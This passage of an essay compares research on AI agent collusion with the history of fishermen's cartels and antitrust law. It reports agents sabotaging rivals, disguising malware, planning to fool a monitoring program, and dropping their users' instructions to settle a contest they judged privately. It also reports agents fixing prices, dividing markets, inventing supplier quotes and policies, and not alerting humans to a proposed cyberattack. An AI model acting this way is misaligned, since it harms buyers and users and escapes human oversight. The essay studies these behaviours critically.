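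Another game tested whom the agents would cooperate with. Eight agents belonged to competing teams, and each could keep its tokens, give them to its own team, spend them against the other team, or put them in a pool that benefited all eight. Spending against the other team fell from 56% of tokens to about 2% during training, then rose to 10–12%. The agents mostly kept the tokens they stopped spending this way, or gave them to their own team. The shared pool never received more than 1%.

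A rival team is different from a group of customers, so this is only weak evidence of how the agents would treat buyers. Still, the laptop sellers are a team in much the same sense, and the buyers are outside it. Agents that cooperated this narrowly might well protect a reliability score while it helped the sellers, but stop when only the buyers would benefit.

Results from Zarov and colleagues also suggest that buyers can't count on one honest seller to tell them about a pact among the rest. When a group had to sign off on a falsified safety report, at least 99% of the agents refused at every stage of training, but the share that also told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40% before recovering to 53% by the end. In a scenario where other agents proposed a cyberattack, the share of runs in which anyone alerted the humans in charge fell from 77% to zero and stayed there. Zarov and colleagues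 suspect this happened because training never rewarded agents for reporting to outsiders, but they have not tested that explanation.

### Three agents and one codebase

In all these games, the researchers chose the measure of success, whether tons of fish or kilowatt-hours. In another of Anthropic's experiments, some agents chose the measure themselves.

Anthropic set three copies of the same Claude model to work on one Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. Each copy had instructions to rewrite the backend in a different programming language, as if three users wanted incompatible things. At first, none of the copies had any information about the others. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model it tested.

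All the models started by fighting, and the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript in automatic status checks, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

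Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out; all but one gave up; all three agreed on a way to end the conflict, which Anthropic calls a truce; or the fight continued unresolved. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were never settled, but with the newer Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In some Mythos 5 episodes, though, one agent first won by force, then undid what it had done and made peace.

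Many of the successful truces look like what a sensible user would want. The agents apologised in notes they left with the code, removed their malicious programs, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to intervene.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter with a contest. They agreed to build the application in each language, measure each version's performance, and give the winner the codebase. In the episode that Anthropic describes in most detail, the Rust agent considered which measures would favour Rust but still seem neutral enough for the others to accept. In its private reasoning, it predicted that Rust would probably win, called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled", and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". After Rust won, the Go and TypeScript agents handed over the codebase and abandoned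 their users' instructions.

### Choosing the measure

Some invented figures show how much the choice of measure can matter.

| | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled per second | 9,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Memory used, in megabytes | 40 | 90 | 250 |
| Days the users' staff need to add a feature | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Rust wins a contest judged on speed or memory use, but TypeScript wins if the measure is how quickly the staff can change the program. An agent that gets to pick the measure has no need to game it, so every number in the table could be accurate. Even if the agents had perfectly enforced a norm against gaming, they still would not have caught the Rust agent. The same problem could arise among the laptop sellers if the one with the fastest deliveries proposed a reliability score that counted late orders heavily and faulty laptops hardly at all.

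The contest still had considerable merits. It ended a fight in which the agents were filling a server with malware, which no user can have wanted. The three instructions conflicted, so at least two users were going to be disappointed whatever the agents did. Performance is a reasonable criterion for a backend, and anyone could check the results. The losers also kept their word, although nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the other agents could have forced them to. A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, presents the contest as an example of how much better Mythos 5 coordinates than earlier models, and raises the possibility that Anthropic had trained it to cooperate.

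An interested party also isn't obviously wrong to suggest a measure. People often do this in negotiations, and the other side can refuse or suggest something else. The other two agents were copies of the same model, so they could presumably have guessed that Rust would do well on performance. Perhaps they did, and thought that losing a fair-looking contest was better than continuing to fight.

But the users never agreed to this. A user who asked for Go may have had a reason that no speed test would measure, such as a staff who know Go and have never used Rust. The losing agents gave away a choice that belonged to their users. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose? (2026)*, a commentary that appeared three days after Anthropic's report, makes that complaint in its title.

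As with the laptop sellers' $40 price rise, how bad the contest looks depends on the comparison. It was probably better for all three users than four hours of sabotage. But the agents could also have stopped and asked the users, as they did in many other truces. Because they didn't, two users lost their chance to object, and all three lost the chance to say what the new backend was for. Asking seems the fairer comparison, since it was possible and would have caused only some delay. The contest could even have gone ahead afterwards, with measures the users had chosen.

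The Rust agent's concern about appearances also counts against it, because it planned to look neutral. If it had told the others that it expected to win on these measures, they could have discounted the proposal or asked for a different test. This evidence comes from one agent's reasoning in one episode, and Anthropic does not report how often the agent that proposed a contest won it.

Anthropic's truce rate measures only whether the agents agreed, not whether the users did well. An episode can count as a truce whether the agents call for a human or give the codebase to whoever chose the test. The 98% rate for Mythos 5 therefore doesn't measure how well it serves its users.

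Calling the contest collusion would be a stretch, since two of the three agents failed at their only task. They look more like employees who settle a dispute between their firms without telling either firm. The danger is how readily they did it. Anderson argues that an important question is now how easily agents will drop their own task for one that a group assigns them, because strong deference to a group makes large-scale collusion more likely. A laptop seller's agent that can be persuaded to abandon its owner's instructions for the sake of peace could also be persuaded to agree to a price floor.

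Agents can use the same ability to coordinate for worse ends. In Anderson's account of the 2026 OpenAI incident, agents shared ways to cheat an evaluation. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran for the same report as the codebase experiment, Claude agents with a private channel began to collude almost immediately.

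## AI sellers that fixed prices and divided markets

In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight Claude agents each bought stock at a wholesale price of 10 and set a retail price to maximise their own profit. Some groups had a private channel. In the first round, one agent proposed both a price agreement and market division in a single message. It reminded its rivals that they all had the same costs, so "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate on who would cover which niches. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

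A price floor hurts buyers if they would have paid less without it. Researchers usually compare prices with the competitive benchmark, the single-round price that Suetens used with student sellers. Anthropic doesn't report that comparison, so its game is good evidence that the agents will agree to fix prices, but it doesn't show how much the agreement costs buyers.

### Sellers who could talk

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a forum post, describes simulated auctions in which three AI buyers and three AI sellers traded for eight rounds. Buyers submitted bids and sellers submitted asking prices without seeing anyone else's current offer, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices. The agents could also use a messaging system, and their prompts didn't mention coordination. Sellers used the system to agree on minimum prices. Some also took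 turns, from round to round, asking slightly less than the others to win the trade, as human cartels often do when they rig bids.

The post measures collusion by having OpenAI's o3 read the record of each game and rate it for illegality out of 10. Grok 4 scored at least 7 in 75% of its games, Claude Opus 4 in 36% and GPT-4o in 23%. The ratings depend heavily on what the agents wrote, so a seller could score highly by proposing a price floor that nobody followed. Some high scores also went to a seller and a buyer who had privately agreed on a price, which is ordinary bargaining outside an auction. The prompts described each agent as solely an execution algorithm, with a different system handling strategy and risk, which may have made the agents less likely to consider whether an agreement was legal.

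*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared prices with a benchmark. Five buyers and five sellers, all running GPT-4.1, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to every seller and $100 to every buyer, and the paper took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. This is more of a convention than a prediction, because with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would clear the market. The sellers could message one another once a round in ten sessions but not in another ten.

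Sellers who could send messages planned to coordinate much more often, and their asking prices stayed above $90 and drew closer together. But their average sale price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages, and the margins of error overlap. Their total profit was lower, at about $451 compared with $613, though these figures are also uncertain. Dividing each profit by the margin per lot suggests that they sold roughly 43 lots instead of 79, out of a possible 150. By the same calculation, the buyers' combined gain fell from about $980 to about $410. The sellers had apparently held out for a high price and missed sales that would have benefited both sides. This harmed buyers, but it was hardly successful collusion, because the sellers lost as well.

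In another version, the sellers' prompt included a message from the chief executive saying that management was now scoring them on the average price of their closed trades and would decommission any agent that didn't keep healthy margins. The average price rose to $96.26, but total profit was no higher, at about $378. This is a case of Goodhart's law, but the score isn't a shared metric because buyers never saw it.

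### Sellers who could see only prices

When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents in its pricing game, they still used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion, and it may well be tacit collusion, since the agents could react only to one another's prices. But matching is weak evidence by itself, because sellers who compete hard over similar goods also tend to end up at the same price. To tell collusion from competition, one has to know how high that price is.

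*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) introduced a test that most later studies copy or adapt. Two GPT-4 agents each set the price for one firm over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and left notes for itself between rounds. It didn't know how demand worked, and nothing in its instructions revealed that its rival was also a program.

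Buyers in this market choose between the two products or buy neither. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1's share of buyers is

exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

The 1 at the end stands for buying nothing. A firm that raises its price therefore loses buyers gradually, some to its rival and some altogether. Each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive benchmark price is about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93.

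Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that a shopkeeper could write without thinking of collusion. Both instructed the agent to make long-run profit its top priority. The first reinforced this with a warning against actions that undermine profitability. The second encouraged the agent to consider risky or aggressive options and included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales.

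Under the second prompt, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, almost halfway from the benchmark to the monopoly price. Prices were higher under the first prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the firms' combined profit was close to the maximum.

One reason may be that the agents were trying to avoid price wars. Most of the sentences in their notes that mentioned price wars were about avoiding them, and these were more common under the first prompt. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran the round. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are real but small compared with the gap between prices and the benchmark, which was 0.22 even under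 the second prompt. A single round may understate them, since a higher price in one round can encourage a higher price in the next.

Other models don't always price this high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices under the first prompt than the second. Prices ended above the benchmark in 76% of runs under the first prompt and 29% under the second, where the average price was below the benchmark. Fish and colleagues report that GPT-5.2, released two years after their original runs, still charged more than the competitive price under the first prompt.

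In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) looked for market division instead. In each of 50 rounds, two firms run by the same model decided how much of each of two goods to make, again without any way to communicate. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity of it the firms made. In the main version, one firm's unit costs were 40 for the first good and 50 for the second, and the other firm's were the reverse.

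Lin and colleagues measured market concentration and consumer surplus. Market concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which is 0.5 when two firms split a market evenly and 1 when one firm has all of it. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. The study reports it as a fraction of its value under competition.

If each firm chose its best quantities for a single round, both goods would sell for about 63. If each firm made only its cheaper good, and as little of it as a monopolist would, the price would be 70 and buyers would keep 67% of the competitive surplus. In a GPT-4.1 run that Lin and colleagues describe as representative, each firm stopped making one good and never resumed, and buyers kept about 73%. By my arithmetic, a firm earning 1,800 a round from the good it kept could have made about 200 more by making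 the other good again for one round.

Market division doesn't always hurt buyers. Each firm gave up the good it was worse at making, perhaps only for that reason. But the agents divided the market the same way when the costs were 49 and 50, a difference too small to be a good reason to abandon a product. Still, many of the six models in the study divided markets, while only a few limited production at buyers' expense. If one laptop agent sold only to students and another only to small offices, an observer would still have to check the students' prices to tell whether the division hurt them.

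### A simulated year of vending machines

Agents in these markets can only set a price or quantity, so they have few ways to misbehave. Vending-Bench Arena, a test run by the AI safety company Andon Labs, is closer to a real business. Several agents each manage a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They look for suppliers, negotiate, set prices and deal with complaints, and they can email one another.

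Claude Opus 4.6 competed there against agents running Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. According to Inc., it organised a price cartel and told one rival that it was coordinating with the GPT-5.2 agent. It also told suppliers that it had lower quotes from other distributors, to get a discount on crisps and drinks. Andon Labs found that it had made up those quotes.

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to run similar simulations with 20 models. They gave the agents no instructions either way about cutting legal or ethical corners. According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, the agents denied refunds, invented company policies and fixed prices. Three of them formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. It collapsed after one member discovered another undercutting the agreed prices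 and called this a "declaration of war". Soltes considers the misconduct deliberate because the agents chose it to make more money.

Later models have behaved differently, though not consistently better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models, and that it also made less money. In July 2026, Andon Labs tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 together. All three were paying $1.50 for a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes.

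The cut makes sense if buyers simply choose the cheapest machine, because Sol would give up one cent of a 65-cent margin and could triple its sales. In that case, the proposal served mainly to keep prices high at the other two machines, and buyers saved a cent. Sol still didn't win the contest. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

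Vending-Bench scores an agent by its bank balance, so it doesn't directly measure what a cartel costs the people buying drinks. The balance is also a shared metric, because businesses might use it to decide which model to use. If a cartel raises the balance, a model can rank higher without being any better at finding suppliers or pleasing customers. Andon Labs described Opus 4.8 as better aligned but worse performing. Fewer cartels may partly explain the worse performance, although a model can lose money in many other ways.

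### How many sellers, and how different

Real competitors would probably use different models with different instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo and colleagues found that two patient agents running DeepSeek-R1 raised prices 22% above the competitive benchmark. The researchers then changed one agent at a time.

- When one agent's prompt made it care only about immediate profit, the price rise fell to 10%. With two such agents it disappeared.
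- When one agent had less access to its competitor's past prices, the rise was 7%.
- When one agent was a Q-learner, a simpler program that learns by trial and error which prices pay, the rise was 2% or 8%, depending on whether the program kept learning.
- When one agent ran a smaller version of the same model, the rise was still 21%. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

The first two results fit the repeated-game condition, since a cartel needs members who care about later rounds and can see when someone cheats. But when Fish and colleagues told both agents that earlier profit was preferable to later profit, prices barely changed, averaging 1.685 against 1.689 without the instruction, and the agents wrote about price wars *more* often. Perhaps a mild preference for early profit is too vague to change what a model does, while an instruction to ignore the future is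 clear enough to do so.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed the cheapest current model from each of four companies, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds in an enlarged version of Fish and colleagues' market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The profit index is 0 when sellers earn competitive profits and 1 when they earn monopoly profits.

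| Four sellers | Average price | Profit index | Runs with stable prices, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

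The GPT sellers' prices drifted so high that many buyers gave up, and the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. Buyers were worse off than under a cartel, but someone who looked only at the sellers' profits might think they were competing fiercely.

Mixing models didn't reliably help buyers. The most profitable market combined Gemini and Claude agents. Lee attributes this to their opening prices, which were exactly 3.00 for every Gemini agent and exactly 2.50 for every Claude agent. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, until the agents more or less stopped adjusting them, so a market that started high tended to stay high. The differences between particular mixes are suggestive at best, because none remains statistically significant on Lee's main test after correction for seven comparisons.

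The market with one of each model came close to competition, but this may be mostly because GPT was unstable, not because the models were different. No market that included GPT, as this one did, settled down in more than 5 of 20 runs, and Lee didn't test a market of three different models without GPT.

A fifth seller probably makes silent collusion harder, but which model the sellers run may matter more. The price rise in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* almost disappeared with five sellers. Lee's four DeepSeek agents averaged 13% above the competitive price, close to the 11% for four sellers in that study, but Lee's four Claude agents averaged 44% above it. Four sellers also have more to gain from colluding than two in Lee's market, because going from two to four lowers the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price from 1.93 to 2.05. None of these figures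 apply to sellers who can talk to each other.

### Does anyone punish a price cut?

In Lee's mixed markets, the sellers that kept prices high didn't earn the most. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and won more of the buyers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only 22% of the time, and Claude did so 18% of the time. Cartels are supposed to last because members punish those who cheat, so it isn't clear that these sellers formed a cartel.

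Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether sellers punish a rival for cutting its price. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared its rival's next moves with the rival's moves in the original. Both versions used the same random draws, so the cut should explain most of any difference.

When one seller cuts its price, the other might lower its own for reasons other than punishment. Suppose two sellers both charge 1.81 and one cuts to 1.63. A rival that maximizes only its current-round profit would also lower its price, by 0.05 to 0.08. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger drop and check whether it makes the original cut unprofitable.

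Of nine pricing agents that were prompted but not specially trained, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. It matched a 10% cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in only 2 of 8 sessions. Many of the other agents seem to have set high prices because they misread the market. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which should not affect a strategy, most of the agents they tested this way changed how far above the benchmark they priced.

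Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, and took this as consistent with reward and punishment. Tran and Yu weakened this part of the case by finding the same pattern in an agent they had told to care only about the current round, which gave it no reason to punish. Tran and Yu didn't test GPT-4, so Fish and colleagues' agents may still have been punishing each other, but buyers paid the higher price whether or not they were.

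Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to train a very small model against different rivals. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself.

An agent trained against copies of itself learned to add a fixed markup and priced near the competitive level. A second agent, trained against a rival that always copied its last price, learned to keep its price high. When paired with a copy of itself, it charged twice its cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but it ignored price cuts, so either seller could have gained by undercutting the other. A third agent, trained against a rival that habitually undercut it, learned to match price cuts. When paired with a copy of itself, it charged the same price as the second agent and earned almost the same profit, but a 10% price cut lost money in four of nine training runs.

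The last two pairs are much like the laptop sellers' two agreements, in that nobody could see the difference from a complete record of prices and profits. The difference matters to buyers because prices could start to fall as soon as one seller tries a discount, unless rivals match every cut and the seller learns not to try again.

None of the language models learned on its own to start a price war, even where a war would have earned more than matching. They hardly ever tried one, so they never learned that it worked. When Tran and Yu forced a war in one of every ten responses to cheating, the agents learned to start them, but mostly in the situations they had trained on.

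An honest agreement about a score could support a cartel only if the agents punish each other, and most of these agents, left to themselves, rarely or never do. An agreement to protect a reliability score would give them an agreed penalty and regular practice in using it. They might use the penalty only to protect the score, as Tran and Yu's agents mostly kept their price wars to familiar situations, or they might start using it to enforce prices too.

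The agents in these experiments formed cartels and divided markets, so they are capable of collusion. But they started with a profit to maximise and, in some cases, a communication channel with no obvious use except collusion. None of the experiments began with a legitimate norm about a metric, so they can't show whether agents that had first agreed to keep a score honest would go on to collude. So far, only the history of human trades can help answer that question.

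## Fishermen who protected their stock and fixed prices

Fishermen face a harder version of the laptop sellers' problem. They usually have to catch less to protect a fish stock, and a cartel also raises prices by selling less.

Suppose the boats in one harbour land 130 tons of fish a year from a stock that can replace only 100, and buyers pay $1 a kilo. The boats agree to land 100 tons, and the price rises to $4. Later they agree to land only 70, and it rises to $7. (The price per kilo in this example is $14 minus 10 cents for each ton landed, so takings peak at 70 tons.) Each agreement cuts landings by 30 tons and raises the price by $3. The first saves the fishery, so buyers pay more but can still buy fish in ten years. The second just raises the boats' takings from $400,000 to $490,000. To tell the two apart, an observer has to know how much fishing the stock can bear, as well as the landings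 and prices.

### Harbour gangs and their rules

The anthropologist James Acheson spent decades documenting how lobstermen in Maine restrain one another. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* (Waring and Acheson, 2017) explains that a lobsterman needs both a state licence and acceptance by a *harbour gang*, the group that fishes from one harbour. A gang can have as few as eight boats and rarely has as many as 50. Each gang claims a territory, typically smaller than 100 square miles, which the law doesn't recognise. Gang members warn an intruder first, then damage or destroy his traps. Damaging traps is a crime, and the victims often retaliate.

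The territories make restraint worthwhile because adult lobsters range over only about 32 km a year. If a gang leaves some lobsters in the sea, its own members have a good chance of catching them later. From the 1950s, though, lobstermen in most gangs competed by setting more and more traps. The legislature repeatedly failed to agree on a statewide limit, so in the 1970s four islands set limits for their own waters. In 1995 the state created seven legal zones, with councils that could adopt trap limits and restrict entry.

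Lobstermen also cut a V-shaped notch in the tails of egg-bearing females, and nobody may ever take a lobster with that mark. *The Evolution of the Maine Lobster V-Notch Practice* (Acheson and Gardner, 2011) analyses this as a prisoner's dilemma, since each lobsterman would do better by selling the marked females while everyone else threw them back. The industry enforced rules itself, but it also lobbied the legislature for this one, for size limits and for a ban on taking egg-bearing lobsters, according to Acheson's university, UMaine.

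Catches have been high for decades, which Waring and Acheson attribute partly to these rules and partly to favourable ecological conditions. Besides conserving lobsters, the gangs fought over territory. Around 1960, fishermen from upper Muscongus Bay moved into waters that two other harbours fished at the mouth of the bay. After years of trap-cutting, the newcomers had won a share of the area. This changed who caught the lobsters, but not necessarily how many were caught.

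The gangs fit much of what Elinor Ostrom found in groups that had managed a shared resource for a long time. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* sets out the conditions, of which there are eight:

- The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group that may use it.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what members may take reflects what they contribute.
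- Most of the people affected by the rules can help to change them.
- Monitors check the resource and its users, and answer to those users.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious breaches.
- Members have a cheap way to settle disputes.
- The government lets the group make its own rules.
- In a large system, small groups work within larger ones.

A gang that warns an intruder before touching his traps is using graduated penalties. Talking can help even without penalties. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) describes experiments in which people who could communicate overused a shared resource less and earned more. GovSim's agents also did better when they could discuss their catches.

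None of the eight conditions protects buyers, so a group could meet all of them and still be a cartel. In practice, the third condition gives a say to the people who catch fish but not to those who buy them, although a catch limit affects buyers too.

### The minimum price and the tie-up

The price agreement in Maine came from a different organisation, the Maine Lobstermen's Association, whose roughly 2,100 members caught about 60% of the state's lobsters. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Motion* (2014) reproduces the government's October 1957 complaint against the association and its president, Leslie Dyer. The complaint alleged that from about June, the members had agreed to set a minimum price, to leave their boats in harbour until dealers paid it (a *tie-up*), and to "induce and compel" every other lobsterman in Maine to do the same.

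Stopping fishing in summer put strong pressure on dealers. Lobsters shed their shells in midsummer and then feed hungrily, so catches rise. A lobster with a new, soft shell has to reach the consumer within 72 hours of reaching the dealer, whereas a hard-shelled one can take five to seven days. Dealers therefore couldn't get through a long tie-up by selling lobsters they had bought earlier.

| | Harbour gangs | Maine Lobstermen's Association in 1957 |
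|---|---|---|
| Members | Rarely more than 50 boats, from one harbour | About 2,100 lobstermen, from across the state |
| Rules | Who may fish an area and, on some islands, how many traps each may set | A minimum price, and no fishing until dealers paid it |
| Enforcement | Warnings, then damage to traps | Pressure on members and non-members |

The tie-up left lobsters in the sea only until dealers gave in. The members would have fished or stayed in harbour depending on the price, regardless of how healthy the stock was.

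The groups' difference in size matters as much as their difference in rules. Maine had about 6,000 licensed lobstermen, so a gang that cut its own catch could hardly move the price. It could gain only if the lobsters it spared were there to catch later. An association with 60% of the catch could gain just by restricting supply to raise the price.

Many lobstermen presumably belonged to both a gang and the association. A gang that could cut a stranger's traps could also cut those of a neighbour who fished during the tie-up, which would be a form of pooled punishment. But the complaint doesn't describe any such punishment, so the case shows only that the lobstermen had the means to carry it out.

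The judgment that ended the case in August 1958 permanently barred the association and its members from fixing or even suggesting prices, and from any agreement to limit the catch. The ban on catch limits applied even if the lobstermen's purpose was to conserve the stock.

The judgment lasted 56 years, until a judge ended it on 21 July 2014. According to the maritime lawyer Nicholas Walsh, in *The End of the Consent Decree*, the association wanted to reorganise as an ordinary business association, but feared that some of its usual work, such as promoting ways to cut costs, might then count as limiting the catch. The U.S. Department of Justice agreed that the judgment might be deterring lawful work on conservation rules. A few people in the industry worried that lobstermen would fix prices or stop fishing again, but the department replied that the Sherman Act already forbade this, with heavier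 penalties than in 1958. By 2014 public bodies limited traps and set minimum and maximum lobster sizes, so lobstermen could support conservation without a private agreement to catch less.

### Sardines and shrimp in court

In 1940 Frank Manaka had a contract to catch sardines for the Del Mar Canning Company in Monterey, California. After losing two chartered boats, he arrived with a third in October, but could sell only one load of fish, and not to Del Mar. Every local cannery had promised to buy sardines only from an association of boat owners, Monterey Sardine Industries. The association assigned boats to each cannery, and it hadn't assigned Manaka's.

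The association claimed to be conserving fish. In *Manaka v. Monterey Sardine Industries* (1941), Judge Fee held that this did not exempt it from antitrust law when no legislation authorised its restrictions and no public authority controlled them. He found that its stated purpose was to reserve fishing for local boat owners as far as possible, assure each of them a profit, and maintain the price. California was already regulating the canneries to conserve the fish.

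The assignments could be seen as a cap on fishing effort. After Manaka left, one of the assigned boats broke down and the association offered to let him return, as it would if it wanted to keep the number of boats constant. But Fee describes a limit on the number of boats, not on the sardines they caught, and Manaka spent the rest of the season fishing from San Pedro, further down the coast. If he was catching the same stock there, keeping him out of Monterey protected the local boats' sales more than it protected the sardines.

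Two weeks before Fee's ruling, the government had obtained its own decree against the association from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. *United States of America v. Monterey Sardine Industries, Inc* (1941) banned the exclusive contracts, the exclusion of non-members and price-fixing with groups of buyers. Unlike the later judgment in Maine, it didn't specifically ban limits on the catch.

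The other well-known case involved nearly all the commercial shrimp and oyster fishermen at five Mississippi ports. As Judge Rives recounts in *Gulf Coast Shrimpers and Oystermans Association v. United States of America* (1956), a nine-member committee set prices. Anyone who sold for less could face a fine, suspension and the loss of the proceeds. Packers who bought from outsiders risked a boycott. In July 1951, several hundred members picketed the docks at Pascagoula and forcibly kept out-of-state fishermen from selling their shrimp.

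This association came uncomfortably close to meeting Ostrom's conditions, with clear membership, rules made by the fishermen and a range of penalties. Its charter mentioned better prices and working conditions, but not protecting shrimp. On appeal, it claimed to be a labour union and relied on the Fishermen's Collective Marketing Act of 1934, which lets fishermen catch and market their products together. It didn't use conservation as a defence. Rives held that it had gone beyond anything the act might allow by shutting out everyone who wouldn't trade at its prices, and upheld the criminal convictions.

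### Did antitrust law cost the fish?

The law professor Jonathan Adler writes in *Conservation Through Collusion* (2004) that "what conservation demands, antitrust condemns." He argues that antitrust law hindered groups that might have prevented overfishing.

Even the terms that look worst could have helped protect the stock. Each boat's catch is hard to monitor at sea, but a cannery can record what it buys, so exclusive contracts make a catch limit easier to enforce. They also stop outsiders from taking the fish that members leave. A minimum price reduces how much canneries buy and supports fishermen's incomes, which may make fishermen less tempted to cheat. Adler concedes that most of the groups mainly wanted money, but argues that motives don't matter if the fish survive. That seems right, and it applies equally to sellers who protect a score for selfish reasons.

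Adler's best evidence comes from the Gulf Coast association. The economists Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found that its minimum prices were generally above the market price for small shrimp and generally at or below it for larger shrimp. Packers therefore had less reason to buy small shrimp, and shrimpers waited until later in the season, when the shrimp had grown. After the convictions, government regulators introduced rules with the same aim.

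A price rule can therefore protect a stock. But the association could have banned small shrimp directly, and its minimum prices for large shrimp did nothing for conservation. The association had little apparent reason to set those prices if buyers would have paid as much anyway.

The sardine evidence is weaker. California's catch fell from more than 500,000 tons a year in the 1930s to less than 20,000 by the early 1950s. Adler suggests that a surviving association might have prevented the collapse, but accepts that changing ocean conditions might have made it inevitable.

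None of the groups Adler describes based its catch on an estimate of how much the stock could replace. A fishermen's union in Massachusetts came closest by limiting how much of each species a boat could land per trip. It combined these limits with minimum prices, and its stated aim was a fair share of the profits. In the invented harbour, such a group might cut its catch to 100 tons or go further and cut it to 70, and its members would earn more at 70.

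The economist Bruce Yandle (1998), in *Antitrust and the Commons*, goes further than Adler and wants Congress to exempt most conservation agreements. Yandle considers overfishing a real danger and monopoly a speculative one, because buyers can usually get fish from somewhere else. The Gulf Coast case offers some support for this. Packers there sometimes asked the price committee for a reduction because they couldn't compete with packers elsewhere. On the other hand, the association wouldn't have needed to block shrimp from other states if outside competition had posed no threat to its prices. (Yandle also attributes to this case the remark about conservation that Fee made in Manaka's.)

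Yandle admits that the authorities cannot know when a restriction exceeds what the stock needs, and concludes that they should leave small groups alone. This is reasonable for a harbour gang, which has little power over prices, but if the authorities left alone a group that controls most of the supply, buyers would pay higher prices whenever its restrictions went too far. I find Adler's proposal that courts use the rule of reason more persuasive, because a court could then ask for evidence about the stock. The Monterey and Mississippi associations would probably have lost even under that rule.

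### A public limit, privately divided

Governments have since avoided some of this difficulty by setting the total catch themselves. In the Bering Sea, the US government sets how much pollock each part of the fleet may catch. Boats used to race one another for their part of the fleet's share, which encouraged owners to buy more equipment than they needed. Several cooperatives asked whether they could divide their share among their members instead. One group expected this to raise productivity by 26%.

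The U.S. Department of Justice's *Digest Of Business Reviews, 2000* (2000) records that the department did not intend to challenge the fishing cooperatives. The government had already fixed the catch, so ending the race for fish was unlikely to reduce output or raise prices. The members wouldn't sell their fish jointly, and in one cooperative they expressly agreed not to collaborate on purchasing, processing or marketing either.

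*Collective Rights–Based Fishery Management* (Holland, 2018) describes how another Bering Sea fleet policed itself. Its boats had to stop fishing for the season once they had accidentally killed too many halibut, so from 1995 some owners shared information about where halibut were. This had limited success, partly because boats stopped cooperating near the end of the season, as the repeated-game model predicts. In 2011 the government gave secure shares of the catch and of the halibut allowance to two cooperatives, which began fining boats that killed too many halibut. Halibut deaths have since stayed well below the cap.

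These fishermen didn't need the minimum price that Adler thought might discourage cheating. But the law had already given them exclusive rights, so they didn't have to keep outsiders away themselves.

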